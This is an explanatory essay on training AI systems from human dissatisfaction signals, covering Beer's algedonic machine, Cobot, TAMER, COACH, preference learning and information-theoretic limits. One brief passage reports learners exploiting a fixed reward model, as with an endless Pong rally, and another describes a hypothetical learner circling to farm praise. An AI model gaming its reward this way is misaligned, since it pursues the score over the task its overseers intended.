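# Human dissatisfaction as a training signal for AI systems

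## What does it mean to train a system on people's dissatisfaction?

Training an AI system on human dissatisfaction means using signs that people disliked its output to change how it behaves. Most of these systems are chatbots or agents, which are programs that carry out tasks for a user with tools such as a web browser. Each is built around a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Users can tell when a reply is bad, even though neither they nor, in most cases, the developers can look at the parameters and identify which ones should change. Users may press a thumbs-down button, send an irritated message, undo an edit or simply leave. A dissatisfaction signal is any observable sign that a person was displeased with a system's output, whether or not they give a reason.

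Suppose a pensioner asks an assistant why a monthly payment has changed. The assistant writes a 500-word reply, and the pensioner answers "no, that's not it".

As training data, the answer "no, that's not it" has three weaknesses. First, a plain yes-or-no verdict carries at most one bit of information, the amount in the answer to a question whose two outcomes are equally likely, while the assistant could have written an enormous number of different replies. Second, the verdict may be mistaken. Perhaps the user skimmed the reply and missed the explanation, asked for something other than what they wanted, or is really upset about the pension. Third, it covers the whole reply, so it doesn't show whether one wrong date spoiled 500 otherwise sound words or the assistant misread the question from the start.

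Developers can also train a system on human judgements that carry more information than a bare signal of dissatisfaction. In a demonstration, a person writes the reply that the assistant should have given, and the network learns to imitate it word by word, so a 500-word reply supplies about 500 targets. A written rule, such as "give the date from which any figure applies", covers cases nobody has complained about yet, but someone has to know in advance what to ask for. In a correction, a person identifies the specific error, for example that the change came in April, not in January.

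Comparison labels from experts come closest to a complaint. A developer pays people to read two replies to the same request and mark the better one, which gives a preference pair. Like a complaint, the label carries at most one bit and covers whole replies. But a user who complains has seen one reply, once, and has no duty to be fair to it, while the paid judge has instructions, time and a second reply for comparison. The developer also picks the requests and can show the same pair to several judges to see whether they agree.

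Two distinctions help to sort complaints, though real complaints often don't fall neatly on one side. The first is between explicit and implicit feedback. Explicit feedback is a reaction that a person deliberately gives as a rating, such as a thumbs-down. Implicit feedback has to be inferred from behaviour, such as rephrasing a request, reversing an edit or leaving. "No, that's not it" sits near the border, because the user means it as a verdict but says it to the assistant in ordinary conversation, and a person or a program still has to recognise it as one. The second distinction is between objecting to something and explaining what is wrong with it, and people often do both at once.

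The other distinction concerns content. Evaluative feedback indicates how good a result was but not what to change, while directive feedback indicates what should have been different. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenClaw-RL*, built a training system for personal agents around this distinction, and *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (2026) repeats it in its account of the field. Their example of directive feedback is a user who tells the agent "you should have checked the file first". A message like "thanks, looks good" is purely evaluative. Every reaction that their system scores has evaluative content, but only some contain a correction, and Wang and colleagues warn that trying to extract a correction from a message that has none produces poor hints and unstable training. Both kinds of feedback can be given deliberately or not. A user who replaces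 a sentence in a draft gives directive feedback without meaning to, while the pensioner's answer was deliberate but only evaluative.

### The training loop

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns from numerical rewards for its own behaviour rather than from examples of correct behaviour. When a system is trained on dissatisfaction, those rewards come directly or indirectly from displeased people. Wang and colleagues' system applies this method to conversation.

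The system first acts according to its policy, the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For an assistant, the policy is the neural network, the situation is the conversation so far, and the actions are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The assistant chooses each token of its reply at random according to these probabilities, so the same question can lead to different replies.

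Then the person reacts. OpenClaw-RL treats the user's next message as the reaction to the previous reply. That message has to reach the server anyway, so the user doesn't need to press a special button.

The next step is to turn the reaction into a number, the reward. Wang and colleagues use a judge, a separate language model that reads the reply together with the user's response to it and returns +1, −1 or 0. The system runs the judge several times and takes the majority answer. "No, that's not it" should score −1. This step is a second possible source of error, since a judge may mistake a new question for a complaint or miss the sarcasm in "great, thanks".

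Finally, a training program changes the parameters to make the behaviour that received the −1 less likely. Judging and training run on separate servers while the agent keeps working, and new parameters take effect only at set points, so no user waits for an update. After each update, replies come from a slightly different policy, and the process repeats.

The judge in this loop needs a real human reaction, but many training runs generate far more replies than people could look at. These runs instead use a reward model, which has learned, often from preference pairs, to predict how people would rate an output. It can score replies that no person has seen, so a limited number of human reactions can guide much more training. But the policy then learns to produce replies that the reward model scores highly, and those scores can be wrong.

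The simplest version of the parameter change, which textbooks call the policy gradient, fits on one line:

$$\Delta\theta = \eta \; r \; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the parameters and $\Delta\theta$ for the change to them, $s$ is the conversation so far, $a$ is the reply, and $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the policy gives to that reply. The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is a list with one entry for each parameter, giving the rate at which the logarithm of the reply's probability would rise if that parameter increased slightly. The reward is $r$, and $\eta$ is a small number that sets the size of the step. Because the list is multiplied by the reward, +1 moves the parameters in the direction that makes the reply more likely, −1 moves them in the opposite direction, and 0 leaves them unchanged. Working systems add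 refinements to this basic rule, such as the limit that Wang and colleagues place on how far one update can push the policy.

The formula shows all three weaknesses of a complaint. First, the person contributes only a single number, $r$. Second, $r$ can have the wrong sign, and the update then makes a good reply less likely. Random errors slow the learning but don't reverse it, provided that the reactions are right more often than wrong. A consistent bias is worse, because the policy learns it. Third, $r$ applies to the whole reply. The probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its words, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum. The gradient therefore has about 500 parts, one for each word, and the same −1 multiplies them all, whether the word belongs to the greeting or to the wrong explanation. The undeserved penalty on the greeting cancels out only over many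 replies, when the greeting also appears in answers that people liked.

A complaint also doesn't show what a better reply would be. Probabilities add up to one, so making one reply less likely must make others more likely. At each word, most of the difference goes to the alternatives that the policy already favoured, and the −1 doesn't indicate whether any of them is what the pensioner wanted.

Yet the pensioner doesn't need to know what a parameter is. A computer uses calculus to work out the gradient, going backwards through the network's layers and covering billions of parameters in one pass. The gradient shows how each parameter affected the chance of that particular reply, not whether the reply was any good. The pensioner supplies that judgment, and the formula needs only the product of the judgment and the gradient.

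The British management theorist Stafford Beer explained the same division of labour with a dog in *Brain of the Firm* (1972). The trainer does not know how the dog works and the dog does not understand human speech, but it does understand a rebuke or a treat. Beer called this kind of channel algedonic, from the Greek for pain and pleasure, and he built a small machine to demonstrate it. A roulette wheel sends a current down one of ten wires, five of which light a red lamp and five a green one. An observer who likes red has two switches, Reward and Punish. Pressing either one moves a strip of wood, which the observer knows nothing about, by one notch and connects one more wire to the red lamp, so the chance of red rises from 50 per cent to 60, then to 70.

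Both switches pull the strip the same way because there are only two lamps, so blaming green has the same effect as praising red. A 500-word reply has no such opposite. Another detail of Beer's machine applies better to AI assistants. In the version he built, one wire always lit green and another always lit red, whatever the strip did, so even a fully trained machine showed the unwanted colour one time in ten. Beer thought this was essential because, if the observer's taste changed, there would still be an occasional green light to reward, which a machine that showed only red would never provide. An assistant's policy needs some variety in its replies for the same reason.

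Beer then added a boss for the observer, who collects ten pounds whenever green lights up and pays ten whenever red does. The boss cannot explain this to a man who understands only colours, so he makes the man's food and lodging depend on green, and the man starts training the machine towards a colour he dislikes. The loop works as well as before. It moves the machine towards whatever the person at the switches rewards, which may not be what that person likes, let alone what is good for anyone.

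### Beer's dial in Chile

By the time the book came out, Beer was trying to use the principle on a country. Salvador Allende's socialist government in Chile had brought him in during 1971 to help run the industries it was nationalising. The result was Project Cybersyn, which Eden Medina, in *Project Cybersyn*, describes as a telex network, forecasting software, an economic simulator and an operations room. In March 1972 Beer proposed a companion project for citizens, now better known as Project Cyberfolk. He argued that television let the government talk to every household daily and at length, while the people could answer only through slow channels such as elections. He distrusted opinion polls because whoever writes the questions decides what people can object to. His alternative was the algedonic meter, a dial that a person could turn anywhere between total disquiet and total satisfaction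 without explaining why. Beer proposed putting the meters in official venues, each with a television set, a properly chosen sample of citizens and about one meter for every three of them, although Evgeny Morozov, quoted on the P2P Foundation's *Project Cyberfolk* page, places them in people's living rooms. The sum of all the readings would appear on a meter in the studio, where both politicians and viewers could watch it during the broadcast. This was a pure dissatisfaction signal, but no training program would have used it, and the politicians would have had to work out for themselves what to change.

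Very little of this was ever built. Medina (2011) records in *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* that parts of Cybersyn went into service, although the whole system was never complete. During a truck owners' strike in October 1972, the government used the telex network to direct fuel and supplies, and by Beer's estimate it carried 2,000 messages a day. No Chilean audience ever used the citizens' dial during a broadcast. Beer's son Simon, an electronic engineer, built ten prototype meters in England and wired them to a large meter that showed the total. Beer also prepared a factory experiment, with a dial in every section and the total displayed at the entrance and in the boss's office, but the military coup of 11 September 1973 came first. The only trial took place at a lecture to about fifteen friends from within the project, who soon learned to rig the system by agreeing to swing between approval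 and disapproval to throw the lecturer. In *The Cybernetic Brain*, Andrew Pickering imagines a less playful version, in which a political party tells its supporters to turn their dials to "unhappy" whatever an opponent says.

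## Can people train a machine with approval and disapproval alone?

In May 2000, the public could use a version of Beer's two switches, Reward and Punish, in a text-based online world called LambdaMOO. Its users typed to each other in shared rooms and acted out gestures with verbs such as "hug" and "comfort". *Cobot*, by Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, describes a program of the same name that they put in one of the busiest rooms, where anyone could reward or punish it. Cobot could already answer questions, and people liked it. Now it also chose one of nine options every few minutes without being prompted. It could stay silent, bring up sports or politics, remark on the mood of the room, introduce two users, or start a local word game called a "roll call". In a roll call, one person announces something, such as that they are tired of Monica Lewinsky, and others join in.

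Users could type "reward" or "punish" to send Cobot a positive or negative number. A hug counted as weaker approval and a spank as weaker disapproval. The program applied each reaction to its most recent unprompted action. This caused some errors, because Cobot also replied when spoken to, and users sometimes rewarded or punished a reply instead. It learned a separate policy for each user and mixed the policies of whoever was in the room, so that a few enthusiasts could not decide its behaviour for everyone.

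In five months Cobot took 63,123 unprompted actions and received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 users, about one reaction for every twenty actions. Most users lost interest quickly, and 218 of them reacted 20 times or fewer. One user, whom Isbell and colleagues call User M, reacted 594 times, and for that user Cobot learned to start a roll call with probability 0.99. User S reacted only 69 times, but Cobot still learned to choose social commentary for that user 38 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent if it had chosen at random. For nearly everyone else the learned policy stayed close to random. Those users may have reacted too seldom, or they may not have had consistent preferences.

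The average reward fell as training went on, so by the standard measure the experiment went badly. Isbell and colleagues offer two explanations, that the novelty wore off and that satisfied users stopped reacting. The behavior of users M and S supports the second, since both gave Cobot less and less feedback even though it had clearly learned what they liked. Reactions can therefore decline even when learning succeeds, and a developer who sees only the reactions can't tell whether users are content or bored.

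### Predicting the trainer

Five months is a long time to learn that someone likes roll calls. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, got much faster results from a single attentive trainer. Their method, TAMER, learns to predict how the trainer will react to each possible action in the current situation and then takes the action with the highest prediction:

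$$a = \arg\max_{a'} \hat{H}(s, a')$$

Here $s$ is the situation and $\hat{H}(s,a')$ is the predicted reaction to action $a'$. When the trainer presses a key, the program subtracts its prediction from the actual reaction and adjusts the prediction to shrink the difference. If it predicted +1 for placing a Tetris piece and the trainer gave −1, the error is −2 and the prediction goes down. The program describes each placement by a few dozen numbers about its effect on the board and puts a weight on each number, rather than storing a separate prediction for every possible board. One negative reaction therefore also lowers the prediction for similar placements that the trainer has never seen, so a few key presses can adjust many predictions.

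TAMER changes nothing when the trainer doesn't press a key, because the person may have looked away or left satisfied. It also doesn't add up future rewards. Knox and Stone reasoned that a person watching a move already considers where it will lead, so their reaction is a full judgment of what just happened. In Tetris, the program made less than one decision per second, so trainers could react to each piece. In Mountain Car, the other task, a simulated car has to rock back and forth between two hills to build up enough speed to climb out. There the program made a decision every 150 milliseconds, too fast for trainers to judge each one, so it spread each key press over its actions from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds earlier.

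In Knox and Stone's experiments, nine people trained programs to play Tetris and nineteen trained programs to drive a simulated car in a task called Mountain Car. At least a quarter of the trainers in each group could not program. In their instructions to the Tetris trainers, Knox and Stone mentioned about ten minutes of practice and fifteen of real training. By the third game, the human-trained programs cleared an average of 65.89 lines per game. Programs that learned from the game itself had cleared five lines or fewer by then, and several needed 100 games or more before they improved at all. After thousands of games, though, the best of them cleared hundreds of thousands of lines per game. Most of the trainers had stopped by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could make the program any better. The gain was smaller in Mountain Car, where the human-trained programs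 beat a standard learning program for about five attempts before the version tuned for longer training caught up.

Results depend a lot on the trainer, which averages don't show. Knox, Glass and colleagues (2012), in *How humans teach agents*, had 79 students train TAMER to play Tetris. Late in training, 47 of the trained programs cleared more than 100 lines per game and 23 cleared one line or none, with few in between. For 60 of the students, the program was designed to make poor moves sometimes, which probably made training harder. The researchers thought poor moves might draw more feedback when a trainer's attention drifted, and so help the program learn. Across all the students, this version didn't get significantly more feedback, and it learned to play worse than a version that always made the move it predicted the trainer would like best.

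### What people mean by praise

TAMER and Cobot were both designed on the assumption that people use reward and punishment in the way the software interprets them. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, tested this with a video game in which 18 people tried to teach a simulated robot, Sophie, to bake a cake. The robot had to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them, pour the batter into a tray and put the tray in the oven. The game had about 10,000 possible situations. The teachers could send only positive or negative messages of variable strength, about either the whole scene or one object in it. Seventeen of the 18 succeeded.

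On average, 69.8 per cent of each person's messages were positive. Most people praised more than they punished even in the first quarter of training, when the robot still performed badly, so its improvement doesn't explain the imbalance. Some said they thought the robot would learn better from encouragement. Others may have given up on punishment because it had no visible effect. Knox and colleagues also found that their Tetris trainers gave more praise than punishment.

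People also used praise to tell the program what to do next. The instructions described the messages as feedback, but 15 of the 18 people sent some praise about an empty bowl or tray sitting on the shelf. The object had done nothing to earn praise, so they meant "pick this up next". They were giving directive feedback through an evaluative channel, and the program could only treat it as approval of what it had just done.

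It is less clear whether trainers tire. Thomaz and colleagues expected feedback to decline, but it rose over the first three quarters of the session, apparently because people noticed that it was working. However, their participants attended only one session and were paid according to how well the robot baked. Cobot's users were volunteers with other things to do in LambdaMOO, and the Tetris trainers stopped when they saw no more to gain. Volunteers' behaviour is probably the better guide to what users of a product will do over months.

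A more basic problem is that people may not intend praise as something to collect as much of as possible, which is how ordinary reinforcement learning treats reward. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015) tested this by asking 39 people to teach animated dogs to go into a house by the path without stepping in the garden. Participants judged single steps on a scale from a mild shock to a few treats. Ho and colleagues then added up the rewards for a dog that followed the path part of the way and cut back through the garden to its starting point. With the strongest possible reaction to a step counted as 1, this loop earned an average of +1.20, and 36 of the 39 participants gave it a positive total. A learner that maximised its total reward would repeat the loop and never enter the house.

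Almost all the participants (92 per cent) agreed that a dog would rather have two scoldings followed by four praises than nothing, so they understood that such a trade could appeal to it. But they used praise to tell the dog that a step was right, and didn't think of it as a reward for the dog to collect. About half even praised dogs that walked the wrong way, as long as they stayed on the path. In a second experiment, 37 people trained a single dog over eight simulated days. They gave less praise for correct steps from the third day onwards, as if they were weaning the dog off it, but 24 of the 37 still gave the dog a net reward for completing the circuit. The dogs' moves were scripted, so the experiments didn't show a program learning to repeat the circuit. *People teach with rewards and punishments as communication, not reinforcements*, by Ho, Cushman and colleagues, later developed further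 the distinction between praise as communication and praise as reward.

Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, call the trap of walking in circles to collect praise the "positive circuits" problem, and note that designers had been avoiding it without saying so. Reinforcement learning usually multiplies a reward that lies $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. With coded rewards, designers rarely set $\gamma$ below 0.9. For human rewards they had mostly chosen lower values, such as 0.75 for the cake-baking robot, and TAMER in effect uses 0. A learner that ignores future praise has no reason to circle back for it, but it also can't plan, so the trainer has to judge every step by where it leads.

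### Praise that depends on what came before

Short-sightedness doesn't help when the trainer's standards change. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, showed how much they can change with another virtual dog, which had to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. Each participant first saw the dog do the same thing twice: trample the green squares, take a clean but roundabout route, or take the best route. On the third run every dog took the roundabout route, and even the sign of the feedback on its first step depended on what the dog had done before. On a scale from −50 to +50, the median score for that step was +24 from people who had watched the dog trample the green squares, −23.5 from those who had already seen the roundabout route twice, and −18 from those who had seen the best route.

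MacGlashan and colleagues concluded that people report something close to what reinforcement learning calls an advantage:

$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$$

$Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the total future reward expected if the learner takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and then behaves as usual, and $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the total expected if it behaves as usual from the start. The advantage is therefore positive for an action that is better than the learner's habit and negative for one that is worse. With made-up values of 2 for trampling, 6 for the roundabout route and 10 for the best route, the roundabout route has an advantage of +4 for a dog that usually tramples and −4 for one that usually takes the best route. Once a behaviour becomes the habit, its advantage is zero, which would explain why trainers stop praising what they have come to expect. The advantage doesn't match people's feedback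 perfectly, because people punished a dog that always took the roundabout route, although its advantage for doing so again should be zero.

Their algorithm, COACH, puts the trainer's reaction in place of $r$ in the policy-gradient formula given earlier. Many reinforcement learning programs have a second component, called a critic, that estimates how well things usually go so that the program can compare each result with that estimate. COACH doesn't need a critic because the trainer has already made the comparison. MacGlashan and colleagues prove that the policy converges to a local optimum, which no small change would improve, provided that the trainer's feedback matches the advantage.

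They also built a case in which TAMER unlearns a correct behaviour because the trainer praises it. A small wheeled robot was supposed to stay still whenever it saw a pink ball and drive forward if it saw only a cylinder. The trainer used a burst of rapid rewards to teach it to stay, then taught it to drive towards the cylinder, and then showed it both objects. The robot correctly stayed, but when the trainer rewarded it once, it drove off.

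For example, suppose that with both objects in view the program predicts a reaction of 5 for staying and 4 for driving forward. It stays, and the trainer, who now regards this as normal, presses the button once, for +1. TAMER then moves its prediction for staying from 5 toward 1. If the update closes half the gap, the prediction drops to 3, and driving forward now has the higher predicted reaction. COACH would have made staying more likely, because any positive feedback makes the action it follows more likely.

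With COACH, MacGlashan and colleagues taught the same robot five behaviours, such as following the ball or shuttling between ball and cylinder, each in under two minutes. The robot chose a movement every 33 milliseconds from camera images that the trainer couldn't see. TAMER learned the three simpler behaviours but kept forgetting parts of them, and it failed at the two that the trainer had to assemble from pieces. The comparison somewhat favours COACH, because the only trainer was a co-author who deliberately used the strategies that COACH was designed for. The researchers had also written the image features by hand to pick out the two objects. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extended COACH to the game Minecraft, where the learner had to work from raw pixels instead of hand-written features.

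COACH also needs trainers to keep paying attention. A trainer who praises the roundabout route as a step forward has to punish it later, or the learner will keep taking it.

### Nine hundred comparisons

With all of these methods, the machine learns only from behavior that a person can watch and react to. That works for Tetris with good features or a robot with five movements, but a neural network that learns an Atari game from the screen may need thousands of hours of play. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, solved this by training a reward model to give feedback in the person's place. They also asked people to compare behavior instead of praising or blaming it. The judges watched two video clips of the learner, each one or two seconds long, and either picked the better one, called it a tie or said that they couldn't compare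 the two.

Three processes ran side by side. The learner practised and tried to earn as much reward as it could from the reward model. The system picked pairs of clips from this practice and sent them to the judge, usually choosing pairs on which several copies of the reward model disagreed. And the reward model kept adjusting to fit all the choices made so far, using a formula that Bradley and Terry had published in 1952 for turning paired comparisons into scores:

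$$P(\text{clip 1 preferred}) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

$R_1$ and $R_2$ are the total rewards that the model assigns to the two clips. If they are equal, the formula gives each clip an even chance of being preferred. If clip 1 scores one point higher, people should prefer it about 73 per cent of the time, and if it scores three points higher, about 95 per cent. Chess ratings also convert a difference in points into a chance of winning. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the choices people made as probable as possible. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that a judge answers at random one time in ten, so that a slip on an obvious pair would not distort the scores.

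Only the difference between the two scores matters, so the judge never has to decide how much praise a clip deserves. This avoids much of the problem of shifting standards, because the judge's mood and expectations at that moment apply to both clips. Christiano and colleagues found that people were much more consistent when comparing clips than when scoring them.

In the best-known result, a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper learned to do a backflip, land upright and repeat it after 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour. Another 800 comparisons taught a different simulated robot to move forward on one leg. The researchers judged these clips themselves. For standard tasks they hired contractors, who got a description of one or two sentences and took three to five seconds per pair. With 700 comparisons, learners scored nearly as well on eight simulated robot tasks as learners trained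 on the true reward. Seven Atari games were harder. Even with 5,500 comparisons, results ranged from beating ordinary training in a car-racing game to not getting past the first level of Q*bert, possibly because one- or two-second clips of that game are confusing.

Overall, people judged less than 1 per cent of what the learners did, and the reward model scored the rest. But people had to keep supplying new comparisons throughout training. When the researchers instead collected all the comparisons at the start and trained the learner against a fixed reward model, the learner found behaviour that scored well but made no sense. In the table-tennis game Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and kept up the same rally indefinitely. New comparisons prevented this because judges saw the odd behaviour and could mark it down.

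Nobody in that project had to write a formula for a good backflip, because someone only had to recognise one. The early experiments show that a person can teach a short, easily judged behaviour that they could not specify. The need for behaviour to be easy to judge is a real restriction. The standard robot tasks had included a penalty for using too much force at the joints, and Christiano and colleagues removed it because a person watching a video can't see force. The learners also started with almost nothing, so Hopper had to find its backflip among random twitches. A pretrained language model can already write many kinds of fluent answers before anyone rates it, so feedback mostly has to make some of them more likely than others, which takes much less feedback.

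## How much information does one complaint carry?

Information theory, the mathematics of sending messages, can measure how much information a learner can get from a reaction. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, measured the information in a message by how many messages the sender could have chosen. A verdict that is equally likely to be thumbs-up or thumbs-down carries one bit, a choice among four equally likely messages carries two, and a choice among $n$ carries $\log_2 n$. Shannon deliberately left meaning out of the measure, so a thumbs-down for a dangerous medical error can carry the same number of bits as a thumbs-down for a weak joke.

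Messages are not always equally likely, and unlikely ones carry more information. An event with probability $p$ carries $-\log_2 p$ bits. Suppose that users dislike 5 per cent of an assistant's replies, and that everyone rates every reply honestly. A complaint then carries 4.3 bits, because it is a surprise, while an approval carries only 0.07 bits. But approvals are nineteen times as common. The average over all verdicts is the entropy:

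$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

With $p = 0.05$, this gives 0.05 × 4.32 + 0.95 × 0.074, or about 0.29 bits per rating. Entropy reaches its maximum of one bit when users dislike half of the replies, and it falls to 0.08 bits when they dislike 1 per cent. The average rating therefore gives developers less information as the assistant improves.

### When some verdicts are wrong

Suppose now that three verdicts in ten come out reversed, at random and whatever the quality of the reply, and that users really dislike half of the replies. The errors alone account for $H(0.3)$, or 0.88 bits, of the uncertainty in each verdict. Only the rest concerns the reply:

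$$I = 1 - H(0.3) \approx 0.12 \text{ bits}$$

An error rate of 30 per cent destroys 88 per cent of the information. The loss is so large because nobody knows which verdicts are wrong. If developers could identify and discard the reversed verdicts, they would keep 0.7 bits per verdict.

Errors make complaints even less reliable when dislike is rare. If users dislike 5 per cent of an assistant's replies, 1,000 ratings will include 50 from dissatisfied users, 35 of whom complain. But 285 of the 950 satisfied users also complain by mistake, so 89 per cent of the complaints are false. In practice, satisfied users probably make fewer errors than dissatisfied ones, since they have little reason to press thumbs-down, but a complaint about a good product still deserves some suspicion.

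| Share of replies disliked | Bits per accurate verdict | Bits per verdict if 30% are reversed | Minimum ratings for 10 bits, with those errors |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.12 | 84 |
| 20% | 0.72 | 0.077 | 130 |
| 5% | 0.29 | 0.023 | 430 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 0.005 | 2,100 |

Suppose a developer is considering ten changes to how an assistant answers pension questions, such as putting the date first or explaining the cause in one sentence instead of a paragraph. Ten yes-or-no choices make $2^{10}$, or 1,024, possible behaviours. If they all seem equally likely to be what users want, finding the right one takes ten bits of information, which ten perfect, evenly split verdicts could in principle provide. If 30 per cent of verdicts are wrong, each carries at most about 0.119 bits, so it takes at least 10 / 0.119, or about 84 verdicts. If only 1 per cent of users rate a reply, the assistant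 has to write about 8,400 replies to collect that many.

Even 84 is an optimistic estimate, because it assumes that every rating answers a well-chosen question. It comes from a formula for noisy binary search, the task of finding one item in an ordered list by asking yes-or-no questions that sometimes get wrong answers. According to *Noisy Sorting Capacity* (2022), an average of about $\log_2 n / (1 - H(p))$ questions is both necessary and sufficient for a long list of $n$ items, where $p$ is the error rate.

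*Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (Gretta and Price, 2023) describes a search that gets close to that number. Every candidate starts with the same weight. The first question splits the total weight in half, for example by asking whether the right candidate is among the first 512. Suppose answers are wrong 30 per cent of the time. If the answer is yes, the weights in the first half are multiplied by 1.4 and those in the second half by 0.6, so the first half now holds 70 per cent of the total. The next question splits the new weights in half, and the process repeats. An occasional wrong answer slows the search but doesn't ruin it, because no candidate's weight drops to zero. A simpler method is to ask each of ten questions about thirty times and accept the majority answer, but that takes around 300 ratings.

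The pensioner judges one reply at a time and is never asked whether the ideal reply is among the first 512. If only one of the 1,024 behaviours is acceptable, almost every verdict is a complaint that rules out a single candidate, and even with perfect verdicts the search takes about 500 tries on average. In practice, a reply with eight of the ten features right will probably please more people than a reply with two. The number of tries needed is therefore somewhere between 10 and 500, depending on how much a partly right reply pleases people.

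Developers can learn more from each judgment by choosing what people judge. Christiano and colleagues did this by asking about clips on which copies of their reward model disagreed. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, applied the idea to a language model with nine billion parameters. The model wrote sixteen replies to each request. A hundred small networks attached to the reward model predicted which reply in each possible pair people would prefer, and the system asked for a verdict on the pair where those predictions varied most. When a request was to say whether a comment was positive or negative, the system asked about "positive" and "Neutral" rather than "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", because a choice between the latter two would have taught it almost nothing.

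This method needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match a standard method that used 200,000. Some of the gain came from updating the model continuously, whereas the standard method collected all its comparisons from the original model. The experiment used a larger model trained on human ratings as the judge, instead of people. Its verdicts included some random variation, but not the errors real users make through boredom or misreading. Asghari and colleagues also predict a thousandfold gain in data efficiency at a million comparisons, but they extrapolated that figure from the curves. Developers of a live product also have less freedom to choose which replies to show, because choosing them for their information value will give some users worse answers.

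### Small differences and rare situations

Most changes to a mature product are small. Suppose that users give a thumbs-down to 5.0 per cent of the rated replies from the current version of an assistant, and that the true rate for a new version is 4.8 per cent. Developers usually look for such a difference with an A/B test, an experiment that assigns users at random to one of the two versions. They typically want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference and accept a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm when there is none. A common rule of thumb gives the number of ratings for each version:

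$$n \approx \frac{16\,p(1-p)}{\delta^2} = \frac{16 \times 0.05 \times 0.95}{0.002^2} = 190{,}000$$

Here $p$ is the thumbs-down rate and $\delta$ is the difference to detect. The factor 16 comes from the chosen chances of a miss and a false alarm. If users rate 1 per cent of replies, each version has to produce 19 million replies. After 380,000 ratings in total, the developer learns whether the new version is better, a yes-or-no answer that carries at most one bit.

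The number of ratings needed is so large mainly because the formula divides by the square of the difference. A difference five times as large needs one twenty-fifth as many ratings, so detecting a drop from 5 to 4 per cent takes only about 7,600 per version. The formula also assumes that the ratings are independent. If a few enthusiastic users supply many of them, as happened with Cobot, the developer needs more ratings.

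A very large service can collect this many ratings. One that wrote a billion replies a day and got ratings on 1 per cent of them could compare two versions in a single day with five million ratings each, enough to detect a difference of about 0.04 percentage points. But a question that turned up once in every ten million replies, perhaps about an unusual combination of two medicines, would get only a hundred replies a day and one rating. To find out whether a new version had doubled the complaint rate for that question, from 5 to 10 per cent, the developer would need about 440 ratings per version, which would take almost two and a half years to collect.

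The overall thumbs-down rate doesn't help either. If the new version gave a bad answer to this question every time, and every user who rated the answer complained, the rate would rise by about a hundred-thousandth of a percentage point. So a service can improve its average behaviour daily while its ratings contain almost no information about the rare cases.

What the system learns elsewhere may carry over to those cases. In TAMER, one negative reaction lowered the predictions for similar Tetris placements that the trainer had never seen. A language model also uses the same parameters for many different requests, so complaints about missing dates in pension answers may improve its answers to tax questions. This works only if the cases that the network treats as similar need similar answers. Two questions about medicines can differ by one word and require opposite advice, so training on the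 common question may worsen the answer to the rare one.

### What feedback can add to control

Control theory, the study of how to steer machines and other systems, puts a limit on what feedback can add. Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, compared controllers that act blindly with controllers that first measure the system. They counted how far each could reduce the entropy of the system's state, meaning the uncertainty about what state it ends up in. They proved that

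$$\Delta H_{\text{closed}} \le \Delta H_{\text{open}} + I(X;C)$$

$\Delta H_{\text{closed}}$ is the entropy reduction with measurement, and $\Delta H_{\text{open}}$ is the largest reduction possible without it. $I(X;C)$ is the number of bits that the controller $C$ obtains about the system's state $X$. Each of these bits therefore allows at most one extra bit of entropy reduction.

Touchette and Lloyd's example is a binary digit that the controller can either flip or leave alone. A lamp in another room works the same way if it is equally likely to be on or off and the only control is a button that toggles it. Pressing the button without looking leaves the chances at 50:50. Looking at the lamp supplies one bit, which is enough for the controller to make sure the lamp ends up off. If the room had a master switch that always turned the lamp off, the controller wouldn't need to look. In a longer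 paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, Touchette and Lloyd note that an action needs no information if it sends every starting state to the same final state.

Applying this theorem to AI training takes some care, because it concerns uncertainty about the state of the system in a single round of measuring and acting. An assistant's developers can read all its parameters, but they don't know what users want. Information theory sets a parallel limit on reducing that uncertainty. Whatever the training algorithm, ratings cannot remove more uncertainty about users' wishes than the information they contain about those wishes.

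The theorem also doesn't measure whether the final state is good. An assistant that gives every pensioner the same wrong date is perfectly predictable, and Touchette and Lloyd treat low entropy as necessary for control but not sufficient. The limit also doesn't restrict how large a change one bit can cause. A developer with two finished models, each with billions of parameters, can use a single yes-or-no verdict to decide which one millions of people will talk to. The size of the change depends on what the developer prepared beforehand.

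### Are a few bits enough?

Much of a language model's training happens in pretraining, when it learns to predict the next token in enormous amounts of text. Researchers disagree about how much reinforcement learning can add afterwards, when each long attempt at a task is judged only once. The philosopher Toby Ord made the pessimistic case in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, October 2025).

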